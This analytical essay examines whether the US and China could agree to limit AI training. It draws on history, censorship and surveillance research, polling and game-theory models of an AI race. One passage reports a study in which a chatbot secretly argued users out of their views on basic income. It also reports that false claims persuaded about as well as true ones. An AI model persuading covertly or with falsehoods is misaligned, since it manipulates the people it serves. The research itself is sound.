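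Acemoglu and Robinson place Austria-Hungary and Russia in the middle row. Emperor Francis I of Austria refused a plan for a steam railroad "lest revolution might come into the country", and the first line was built only after he died in 1835. High officials had feared since the 1790s that factories would create a working class with revolutionary ideas. Russia, they write, built only one railway line in the thirty years of Nicholas I's reign, because the state expected industry to gather discontented workers in cities and railways to let them move about. Britain's aristocracy was more secure and did not resist industrialization. Prussia's landowners opposed it until about 1850, then allied with the industrialists in a way that protected their position.

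Acemoglu and Robinson call these interpretations "necessarily speculative", and they had no measure of how secure each ruling class was. Knowing that Britain industrialized makes it easy to find reasons to call its aristocracy entrenched. China's Communist Party is also hard to classify today. It faces no organized rival, which suggests the bottom row, but it also goes to great lengths to control what people read, as a government in the middle row would, and the model gives opposite predictions for the two rows.

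### What a foreign threat changes

After Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856, the new tsar, Alexander II, began building railways on a large scale, freed the serfs and brought in a Western legal system. He had concluded that backwardness left Russia open to attack, and Acemoglu and Robinson think he was probably right. But industrialization also brought unrest to the cities, as had been feared, and led up to the revolution of 1905. Japan's rulers began similar reforms after an American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853, but they also strengthened the central government and left much of industry to a few wealthy families close to it.

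Acemoglu and Robinson capture this by adding a foreign power that may invade, and whose chance of success grows with its technological lead. The ruler loses everything in an invasion, so they multiply each side of the condition by his chance of avoiding one. Suppose that chance is 55% if he adopts the technology and 50% if he blocks it. For the ruler in the middle row, adopting is now worth 0.66 × 0.55, or 0.363, and blocking is worth 0.70 × 0.50, or 0.35. He therefore adopts the technology, which he would have blocked without the threat of invasion.

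When the threat disappears, a ruler again has reason to block the technology. Acemoglu and Robinson did not write about treaties, but their argument applies directly to Wentworth's bargain. If Beijing develops advanced AI mainly because Washington does, and would otherwise see it as a danger to the Party, an agreement that removed the American threat would leave China's leaders with their own reason to limit the technology. They would need less policing than a government that wanted to race.

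The argument holds only under three demanding conditions. First, China's rulers have to be in the middle row, secure enough to block a technology but insecure enough to want to. Second, the agreement must remove the foreign threat. A freeze on new training might not, because the United States would keep the better models it already had. In the model, a larger foreign lead makes blocking less attractive, which gives some support to Lao Mein's view that China would not stop while behind. Finally, Beijing would have to believe that the United States was complying. If it suspected a breakout, a secret advance by the other side, the threat would return and blocking would again become less attractive.

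A ruler can also promote some uses of a technology and restrict others. In the early nineteenth century, the Prussian state favored industries with military uses and was suspicious of the rest, including railways. A modern government could likewise keep chatbots from the public while building AI for its army. That would restrain public use but would not help a rival who wanted limits on training.

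All this depends on the assumption that the technology weakens the ruler. Acemoglu and Robinson state that without this assumption, rulers would never block a technology. The assumption may be wrong for AI.

### Technologies that the Party turned to its own use

The internet was expected to threaten rulers. In March 2000, President Bill Clinton compared China's attempts to control it to nailing Jell-O to a wall. By 2003 the Ministry of Public Security was operating the Great Firewall, which stops computers in China from reaching selected foreign sites. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, found that 9 of the world's 20 most visited news sites were blocked, including the BBC and the New York Times. Domestic publishers censor themselves or follow orders from the Party's Propaganda Department, and social media platforms filter keywords and delete posts.

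People could get around China's internet censorship with tools that were free or cost up to $25 a month, and when Chen and Yang began their research no Chinese law explicitly regulated such tools. The government could have disrupted them far more thoroughly, as it did with some of the cheaper ones each March while the national legislature met, but it left them alone for most of the year, presumably because businesses needed them. Still, only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly paid for one, according to a 2010 estimate, and in 2017 the ten most visited sites in China were all domestic.

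The Party thus got the commercial benefits of the internet without losing control of what most people read. It did so mainly by pressuring the companies that carry information, and it rarely pressured ordinary readers. The filing system for chatbots works in much the same way.

Facial recognition has been even more useful to the government. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, asked whether unrest leads Chinese officials to buy it, whether it then reduces unrest, and what the purchases do for the companies. They combined three sets of records:

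- 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports;
- almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, of which 28,023 were for public security and went to facial-recognition companies;
- the software that 7,837 such companies registered with the government, and their export deals.

One of the contracts, with a police department in Heilongjiang province in 2018, required a system covering at least 30 million people.

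The economists first compared each prefecture, an administrative unit below the province, with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (some 18 incidents), purchases of facial recognition for public security rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter (roughly 0.7 contracts). The average was 1.7 contracts a quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new hires worked at desks.

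Fast-growing cities might have both more protests and more money for cameras. To account for this, Beraja and colleagues predicted unrest from the weather, which affects whether people protest but has no obvious connection with police budgets. A statistical procedure chose the best predictors from 18 weather measures, combined with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China on the same day. Unrest predicted this way raised purchases by about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, so the link is probably causal.

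They used the weather again to test whether the purchases reduced protest. They compared how strongly protest responded to favorable weather in prefectures with different amounts of AI, because police buy the technology where protests are common and a simple count of protests would mislead. A one-standard-deviation increase in the stock of public security AI weakened the response by about a quarter, and a larger joint stock of AI and cameras weakened it by about half. Cameras alone had no such effect, nor did AI bought by bodies such as public hospitals and schools.

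This second result is less secure than the first. The weather is random, but officials choose how much AI to buy, and those who buy a lot may also suppress protest in other ways. Beraja and colleagues checked for differences in past unrest, police hiring and officials' career prospects and found that none explained the result. In the simplest version of their analysis, though, the estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level.

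The companies gained too. Within two years of a first police contract in a restive prefecture, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%, some of them for commercial customers. Its chance of starting to export rose by three to four percentage points, from a very low base. Companies that won no contracts did not appear to suffer.

In this case a ruler's fear of unrest led to more AI, whereas Wentworth's argument depends on such fear leading to less. In terms of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, adopting the technology makes the incumbent safer, so he has no reason to block it. But the finding is narrow. Beraja and colleagues write that they do not think China's stability depends mainly on AI, and that they could not tell whether facial recognition grew at the expense of other kinds of AI. They excluded national events, so they measured control of local incidents,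 not of a crisis that spreads across the country. Their data also end before ChatGPT's release.

A limit on large training runs would barely reduce this benefit. The police already have facial recognition, and it uses models far smaller than the frontier language models that such a limit would cover. Beijing could sign Wentworth's bargain and keep its facial recognition systems. It would give up the next generation of general-purpose models, whose effect on its power is much harder to predict.

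### Whether chatbots could turn citizens against a ruler

Anyone can ask a chatbot questions, unlike a police facial-recognition system. How much a ruler should fear an uncensored chatbot depends on whether people would ask it about politics and whether the answers would change their minds. Chen and Yang studied the same two questions about the uncensored web.

From 2015 to 2017, the researchers ran an experiment with university students in Beijing. The sample was 1,800 students according to their 2018 draft, but roughly 1,400 according to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a Stanford research center's summary of the version published in 2019. Some students kept their ordinary, censored connection. Others got 18 months of free access to a tool for bypassing the Great Firewall. Some of these students were also encouraged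 to read foreign news for four months, first through newsletters and then through quizzes with small cash prizes. The researchers could see which foreign sites the students with the tool visited.

Free access alone had almost no effect. Nearly half of the students never used the tool, and fewer than 5% of those without encouragement used it to read foreign news. The encouraged students went from spending almost no time on the Chinese edition of the New York Times to spending 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading after the prizes stopped. When the free subscription ended, about 23% of these newly exposed students paid to continue. Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated the value of uncensored news, not that they had been afraid or permanently uninterested.

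By SCCEI's account, students who read it reported 21.3% less trust in the government than students without access and were 64% more likely to plan on graduate school abroad. They also became more pessimistic about economic growth and more likely to want changes in China's institutions, but no more likely to plan a protest. The knowledge spread slowly. When one student read about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly.

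These findings could reassure or alarm a ruler. Chen and Yang used their estimates to simulate giving many more students access to the uncensored internet, and found that censorship would survive because most would not bother to look. But if all students were also encouraged as the experiment's participants had been, enough would read foreign news for the whole student body to become informed. This kind of censorship therefore depends on most people staying uninterested. The simulation did not include a response from the government, which would presumably tighten censorship, and students at Beijing universities are not typical of the population.

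Chatbots might supply the missing encouragement. Someone who would never open a foreign newspaper might ask an uncensored model why apartment prices were falling and learn something about the government in the process. An American experiment provides partial evidence on how often this would happen.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service that 3,160 registered voters used for everyday purposes. For some of them, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their view of a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The researchers chose this policy because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it fits into conversations about work and money. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent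 to about 1 percentage point in a yes-or-no vote, and the change in votes was too small to distinguish from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The main obstacle was that basic income often didn't come up. After five weeks, only a third of the users with the secret persuader had had a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, but 40% of users still never encountered the subject. Dividing the effect by the share of users who did encounter it gives about 0.06 standard deviations, a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. Brief remarks in a conversation about something else seem to persuade less than a direct argument.

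AI is very good at changing people's minds once they argue with it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, elite debaters and professional canvassers in nearly 19,000 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The AI moved opinions on British policy issues by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters, who had chosen the issues themselves and been paid to prepare. It raised more than three times as much extra money for charity as canvassers from a firm that had long collected for the same cause.

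The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had been coached against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much opinion moved. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell them apart.

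Most of the effect then wore off. Five to ten months later, a shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. The effect on donations had vanished when researchers retested it after about four and a half months. The Beijing students' opinions lasted much better, probably because they kept reading, whereas the British participants talked for about 14 minutes and returned to their usual sources. A foreign chatbot would therefore be most dangerous to an authoritarian government if people used it habitually, which the government can usually prevent by blocking it.

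Persuasion may even favor the ruler. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever builds and controls the systems could gain power, because they decide which positions a model will argue for. In China, companies build the chatbots, but the state decides through its approval tests which political answers reach the public. Officials would run into the same obstacle as Velez and colleagues if they tried to slip propaganda into conversations about recipes. But unlike a foreign company, they can require pupils or employees to discuss a subject with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues tried something similar, paying users to talk about social media with a chatbot that secretly favored it. Opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later.

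Neither persuasion experiment took place in a censored country, which could matter a great deal. British and American users hear both sides of most questions, so a chatbot's argument adds little that is new. A Chinese user might learn of an event that domestic media had never reported, and Chen and Yang's results suggest that such facts can do lasting damage to trust. On the other hand, Velez and colleagues tested beliefs about a basic income, which are easy to change. Beliefs about whether the Party should rule are probably harder to shift.

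### Agents, lost jobs and the longer run

Unlike chatbots, which only answer questions, AI agents carry out tasks such as writing software or handling a company's accounts. None of the experiments measured how agents affect a ruler's power, and there are arguments both ways. An agent that does the work of officials and police makes a government less dependent on people who might refuse an order. The fall in police hiring that Beraja and colleagues found is a small step in that direction. But the same agent in private hands could let a few people do what once required a large organization that the state could watch.

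Agents could also take over much office work, which makes Acemoglu and Robinson's point about troops relevant. A loyal group, such as urban graduates, could become discontented if its members lost their work to machines, and the police would have little experience of where unrest among them might break out. Surveillance AI could help the police predict where. But the evidence that surveillance works comes from changes in the weather, which affect how many people protest on a given day but not why they are angry. This evidence cannot show whether cameras would contain unrest among millions of people who had lost their careers.

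The historical evidence also covers much longer periods than the statistical evidence. Beraja and colleagues measured unrest by the quarter and followed companies for two years after a contract. Half a century passed between Russia's turn to industry and the revolution of 1905, and Britain's aristocracy lost power so gradually that it never had a clear moment to resist. A technology can strengthen a ruler for years while creating the class that eventually replaces him. Beraja and colleagues suggest that AI may further entrench China's government, but seven years of unrest records cannot establish whether it will do so in the long run. A leader who expects to be in office for another decade may not care about effects that come later.

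If, as the experiments suggest, few people look for forbidden information and secret persuasion barely works, Chinese officials' long lists of test questions for chatbots seem excessive. Officials may overestimate the danger. They may also be guarding against the rare case in Chen and Yang's simulation, where interest in uncensored news rises everywhere at once and the system of control fails quickly. That fear would be reasonable even if the average user never asked a political question.

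But Beijing can act on such a fear on its own, through its controls on what people in China can use. An American model would have to get past these controls to threaten the Party at home. This would most likely happen with a powerful model that anyone can download, copy and run offline. To prevent that, Beijing would want Washington to restrict the publication of models, which is different from limiting their size.

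## American motives other than safety: surveys and the political record

Washington would need a reason to offer a bargain over AI training, and Wentworth gave none. Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, and fear of losing control of it is among their main reasons. But the measures that American governments have taken for reasons other than safety mostly concern electricity, children and what governments can demand from their suppliers.

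### What Americans tell pollsters

In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked 2,140 adults whether AI in the United States was developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% chose "too quickly" and 8% "too slowly". Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too quickly". The overall share had barely changed since February, when 63% of 5,119 adults gave the same answer in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

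Fewer people want a complete stop. In a September poll of more than 2,000 adults for Politico, 48% agreed that AI was advanced enough for development to pause outright (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, was that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Just before the November midterm elections, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

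Safety motives are as common as economic ones. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Slightly under half said the same of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In the Politico poll, about two thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. But in an early summer poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, while only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Because so few voters prioritize AI, their fear of it gives a president little reason to bargain with Beijing.

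Worries about money are more immediate. The share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (2026). In another poll, 29% chose higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% chose blackouts and 21% chose job losses, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. Americans also worry about schools. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 64% expected AI to do more harm than good in education, up from 54% a year earlier.

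Most Americans also distrust both companies and the government on AI. In Pew's February survey, 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and 67% had little or none in the government to regulate it. This distrust of the government depends partly on who is in office. Between 2024 and 2026, it rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) also found growing anger, with 30% of Americans saying in August that AI made them angry, compared with 19% in late 2024.

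### How the wording changes the answer

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters a series of forced-choice questions. The results below come from the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Respondents came from online panels that anyone can join, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the differences in results between questions.

| Choice offered | Result |
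|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% standards, 8% no regulation |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| The same ban, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| A ban on local data centers, or data centers without AI rules | 57% ban, 21% no rules |
| A ban on local data centers, or data centers with AI guardrails | 38% ban, 47% guardrails |

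Support for banning stronger AI was thus either 21% or 63%, depending on the alternative. A campaigner could quote either number.

Answers to questions that mention China vary just as much. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) notes that respondents to the Politico poll were split on whether to slow down if the country might fall behind. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a majority preferred stricter rules even at the risk of losing the American lead. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten favored careful development and two in ten favored a rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China. The wording may account for some of the variation, since "careful" is an attractive word and hardly anyone wants to "fall behind".

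Americans have a moderate desire for their country to lead in AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. The share was 26% among adults under 30 and 56% among those 65 and older. 12% thought the United States was ahead of China, while 36% thought China was ahead.

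These questions about the trade-off all describe the United States slowing down while China continues. Wentworth's bargain would slow both, which removes the drawback respondents were weighing, but many of them might doubt that China would comply. Support for a mutual limit could be higher or lower than any of these figures. The closest evidence is a University of Maryland survey about a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Researchers first gave respondents arguments for and against the treaty, including that enemies who kept such weapons could gain the upper hand. Afterwards, 74% favored the treaty and an international agency to enforce it, down from 81% in 2024, with no significant difference between political parties.

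### Surveys in China

In surveys, Chinese respondents are far more positive about AI than Americans. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, reported in Stanford's AI Index the following year, 83% of Chinese respondents said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The public relations firm Edelman found in its 2025 annual trust survey that 72% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. Few surveys have asked the Chinese public about slowing AI down. After Western researchers called for a six-month pause in 2023, Yi Zeng's institute in Beijing asked 566 people in China about the idea. Over 90% wanted an ethics and safety framework for large models, but only a minority wanted the pause.

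There are two reasons to discount these numbers. Online samples in China contain too many educated city dwellers, as Ipsos warns, and respondents may hide what they think. Carter, Carter and Schick tested the second possibility in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024) with a list experiment. Some respondents see a list of harmless statements, others see the same list plus a sensitive one, and everyone reports only how many they agree with. The difference between the two averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement, without anyone having to admit it. Support for the Communist Party was above 90% when the researchers asked directly and between 50% and 70% when they used lists.

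Opinions about AI products are less dangerous to express than opinions about the Party, so the distortion is probably smaller. The optimism may be largely genuine, since new technology in China has come with rising incomes. But asking whether the state should slow AI down is closer to asking about the leadership's judgment, because the leadership promotes AI throughout the economy. Sheehan's observation that worry about jobs has risen sharply in China also suggests that the 2024 and 2025 figures are out of date.

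### Job losses

Economists have found much smaller effects on employment than the public expects. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, although the title of their paper begins "No Widespread Displacement". The Banque de France found in October that French employers had cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else may explain part of the decline.

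The Washington Times (2026) cites an estimate by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, that AI had eliminated about 12,700 jobs while data centers had created 119,900. Even if the estimate is right, a copywriter who loses work to AI is unlikely to get one of the new jobs as an electrician.

Almost three quarters of Americans want the government to act against job losses from AI, according to an Ipsos poll in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026). The resulting measures have been narrow. In August 2025 Illinois prohibited the use of AI to provide psychotherapy, which restrains public use in one occupation but not the training of AI models. State officials said the law would protect patients and therapists' jobs. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed that companies report layoffs caused by AI,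 which would not limit training or use.

### Data centers

Local opposition to data centers has had a larger effect. The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, reports that moratoriums are spreading across the country and that public opposition has stalled or blocked more than $100 billion of projects. That is nearly three times the cost of the largest site Epoch AI had found. Politicians on the left and right have taken up the cause. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed letting local governments refuse data centers.

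In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area and 48% were strongly opposed, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Only 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found 49% against data centers at about the same time, but its survey offered a neutral option, which 30% chose.

It is harder to establish why people oppose data centers than how many do. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons, half mentioned the resources that data centers consume, mainly water and energy. About a fifth mentioned traffic and other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned higher bills or other costs. Far fewer mentioned fears about AI itself. The National Security Institute reached a different conclusion from a randomized experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants.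 It found that people's opinions of data centers mostly reflected their opinions of the AI industry, whereas they judged the other facilities on their own merits.

The AI Policy Institute's results give some support to this second reading. The guardrails it offered covered safety, security, transparency and retraining for workers, but not water or electricity, and they still drew away a third of the support for a local ban. Some respondents may have preferred whatever sounded like a compromise. Energy bills clearly matter too, since only 12% in the poll that RealClearPolling describes would support a data center that added $50 to monthly energy costs.

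A moratorium restrains hardware only where it applies, and a developer can build in another county or country. If enough places refused, the largest training runs would grow more slowly. American voters could then slow AI development without anyone having decided to. But the military could still build on its own land, and a rival would gain from the delay.

### Protection of minors

California's law on companion chatbots has applied since January 2026. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Operators must also take steps to keep sexually explicit material from these users. A bill that Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025 would go further and ban AI companions for minors, much as China's new rules do.

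These measures restrict how the public uses AI and what content it produces. A company can comply by checking ages and filtering answers, whatever the size of its model. The United States and China have similar rules, partly in response to the death of a Florida teenager, but neither needs the other's cooperation to protect its own children. The similarity is therefore poor evidence that they could agree on anything harder.

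### What the government demands from AI companies

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that distorts their output. The order limits the content of models the government buys but leaves companies free to sell different ones to everyone else. It mostly steers AI towards the government's wishes.

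China's demand for "Socialist Core Values" has a similar purpose but applies much more widely, because it covers every public chatbot. This difference in scope could shrink in practice, because the US federal government is a large customer and a company may find it cheaper to train one model that meets federal requirements than to maintain two.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when the company sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defense contracts. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, October 2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills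 Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

The designation penalizes a company for trying to restrain the government's own use of AI, and it places no limit on training, content or hardware. Beijing keeps the same freedom by leaving most state use outside its AI rules. A government that rejects a supplier's conditions might still accept a treaty, because a treaty would also bind its rival. But Washington would probably resist terms that covered military use. The dispute also suggests that Washington can put strong pressure on an American lab, which it would need to do to enforce a limit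 on training.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the American economist Bruce Yandle used laws against selling alcohol on Sundays to explain how groups with different reasons come to support the same rule. Baptists backed the laws because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because the legal shops had to close. The two groups never had to meet. The Baptists supplied an argument that politicians could repeat in public, while the bootleggers had money at stake and so kept pressing politicians to keep the laws. Wentworth's claim that the parties' reasons do not matter as long as they keep the limits applies the same idea to international agreements.

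The fight over state AI laws is a good test of whether motives other than safety matter in American politics. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most of their AI rules. Child-safety groups, AI safety campaigners, and state officials from both parties who wanted to keep their powers opposed the ban. Musicians and actors joined them to defend state laws against copying a person's voice or face. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

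The artists come closest to Yandle's bootleggers because their income is at stake, though their trade is legal, and they remain active. In March 2026 the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations, commissioned a survey in which AI guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than leading China in technology (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). The result supports the campaign's position, but it agrees with the AP-NORC poll.

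Critics say such alliances split once their members have to agree on details, and the same fight supports that view. Two days before the Senate vote, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, accepted a five-year ban on state AI rules with exceptions for children and artists. She withdrew her support a day later, after other opponents of the ban called the exceptions too weak. In December 2025 Trump ordered his staff to draft a federal law that would override state AI rules except those on child safety, which would satisfy only one part of the coalition. The public is similarly divided. The AI Policy Institute found that 50% of voters would let states regulate AI until Congress acts, 20% would let them regulate it indefinitely, and only 16% would bar them from regulating it.

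The coalition won when its members only had to agree on what to reject. A treaty limit on training would require agreement on a threshold, on exemptions and on who may inspect what. Songwriters and parents have no particular interest in the size of a training run, and they could drop out as soon as they had what they wanted. The coalition in Yandle's own example has the same weakness, because the Baptists would gladly have added strict policing of illegal sales, which would have ruined the bootleggers.

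### Which motives need an agreement with China

| Motive | American measure | What it limits | What an agreement with China would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | State ban on AI therapy | Public use | Some delay in job losses, if it slowed training |
| Power bills, water and local life | Local moratoriums | Hardware, in one place | Less demand for new sites, if it capped training |
| Protection of minors | State rules on companion chatbots | Public use and content | Nothing |
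| Ideological bias | Federal purchasing order | Content of models the government buys | Nothing |
| Authority over AI companies | Supply-chain designation | Nothing; it penalizes a company's limits on military use | Nothing, and it could restrict the government |
| Lead over China | Export controls | Hardware sold abroad | A benefit only if the terms kept the United States ahead |

Domestic law can satisfy most of these motives. Jobs are a partial exception, because a country that keeps AI out of an occupation such as bookkeeping may lose the work to foreign firms that use it. Tariffs and licensing rules can reduce that loss without a treaty. A cap on training shared by the United States and China would delay better models in both countries, but employers could keep replacing workers with existing models.

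An agreement might still help domestic campaigners indirectly. Developers can use Trump's argument about keeping the lead over China to oppose a moratorium on data centers. A verified limit on both countries would weaken that argument, so people who care only about their electricity bills have some reason to welcome a treaty, though probably not enough to campaign for one.

Americans who fear autonomous weapons or losing control of AI most need China's cooperation, because an American law cannot stop people in other countries from building such weapons or losing control of AI. Fear of losing control is a safety motive, and fear of autonomous weapons is at least partly one, since supporters of the weapons treaty are responding to the risk that such weapons get out of control. Wentworth thought that Beijing could join a treaty without fearing AI itself. Washington would have much less reason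 to offer one if it did not fear AI.

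## Game models of an agreement between rivals with different motives

A government that fears losing control of AI and a rival with other motives might agree on a pause and keep to it, depending on how each ranks the possible outcomes. Game models make these rankings explicit. They also let researchers replace one government's fear of catastrophe with a fear of losing power and calculate whether the agreement would still hold, which laws and surveys cannot show.

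### How each side ranks four outcomes

Suppose that two states each choose whether to pause the training of more powerful models or to advance. Each state then faces four possible outcomes:

- **C** (cooperation): both pause.
- **T** (temptation): it advances while its rival pauses.
- **R** (race): both advance.
- **S** (the "sucker's" outcome): it pauses while its rival advances.

How a state ranks these outcomes determines which game it is playing. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985), an essay on how states cooperate without a government above them, describes the main games.

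| Game | Ranking | What the state does |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > C > R > S | Advances whatever its rival does, unless something deters it |
| Assurance game, or stag hunt | C > T > R > S | Pauses if it is sure that its rival will pause |
| Chicken | T > C > S > R | Advances if it expects its rival to pause, and pauses if it expects its rival to advance |
| Deadlock | T > R > C > S | Advances, and gains nothing from an agreement |

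The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who surround a stag. If all of them stay at their posts, all eat well. If one leaves to chase a passing rabbit, he eats a little and the others go hungry. Each hunter prefers the stag, so he gains nothing by leaving if the others stay, but he will chase the rabbit if he doubts that they will. In a prisoner's dilemma, trust is not enough, because a state does best by advancing even when it is certain that its rival will show restraint.

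The rankings do not include a state's reasons. A government that ranks a joint pause first because it expects machines to escape human control will act like one that ranks it first because it expects a revolution, and to that extent Wentworth was right that reasons do not matter. But the reasons produce the ranking, so if a government's reason no longer applies, its ranking may change, and the game would change with it.

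The two states may also be playing different games. In Lao Mein's account, a tie counts as a defeat, so China is in deadlock. It prefers a race to a joint pause, and no American preference could produce an agreement. If China were instead in a prisoner's dilemma and the United States in an assurance game, both would prefer a joint pause to a race. China would still cheat if it could get away with it, and the United States would pause only if it could catch China cheating. An agreement therefore requires both sides to prefer a joint pause to a race, and something to deter any side that would rather keep developing AI while the other pauses.

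Oye repeats Wagner's warning, in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are often poor models of real conflicts. An analyst should first consider whether the states in conflict have any common interest, and only then ask why they failed to act on it. The absence of an AI treaty is as consistent with deadlock, in which the states have no common interest in cooperating, as with a prisoner's dilemma.

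Repetition can make cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that cheats in one round loses its rival's cooperation in later rounds. Oye adds that this works only if one round does not change later payoffs very much. Annual military budgets roughly meet that condition. An AI breakout that gave one side a decisive lead would be more like a surprise attack, which does not meet it.

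### How much fear turns a race into a pause

In most models of the AI race, whether states prefer to stop depends on how dangerous AI seems to them. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, two countries each choose between a normal and an accelerated program. They tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the perceived risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, also finds that cumulative risks such as misuse could create the conditions for cooperation.

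*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026, derives a simple threshold. Let winning be worth W, let losing control of AI cost D, and let q be the probability that the winner loses control. If nobody builds the system, both sides get zero. A state that builds alone can expect (1 − q)W − qD, which is less than zero when

q > W / (W + D)

If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The race is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and an assurance game above it. The model can also produce deadlock at low values of q, because losing the race hurts less than winning helps or because one side expects to win. The second condition could apply to the United States as easily as to China.

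Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar conclusion with a more detailed model, in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Two of the seven belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. They measure the cost of catastrophe against the value of winning safely, which they set at 1. For two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, their formulas give these results:

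- Below a cost of about 1.6, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause.
- Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

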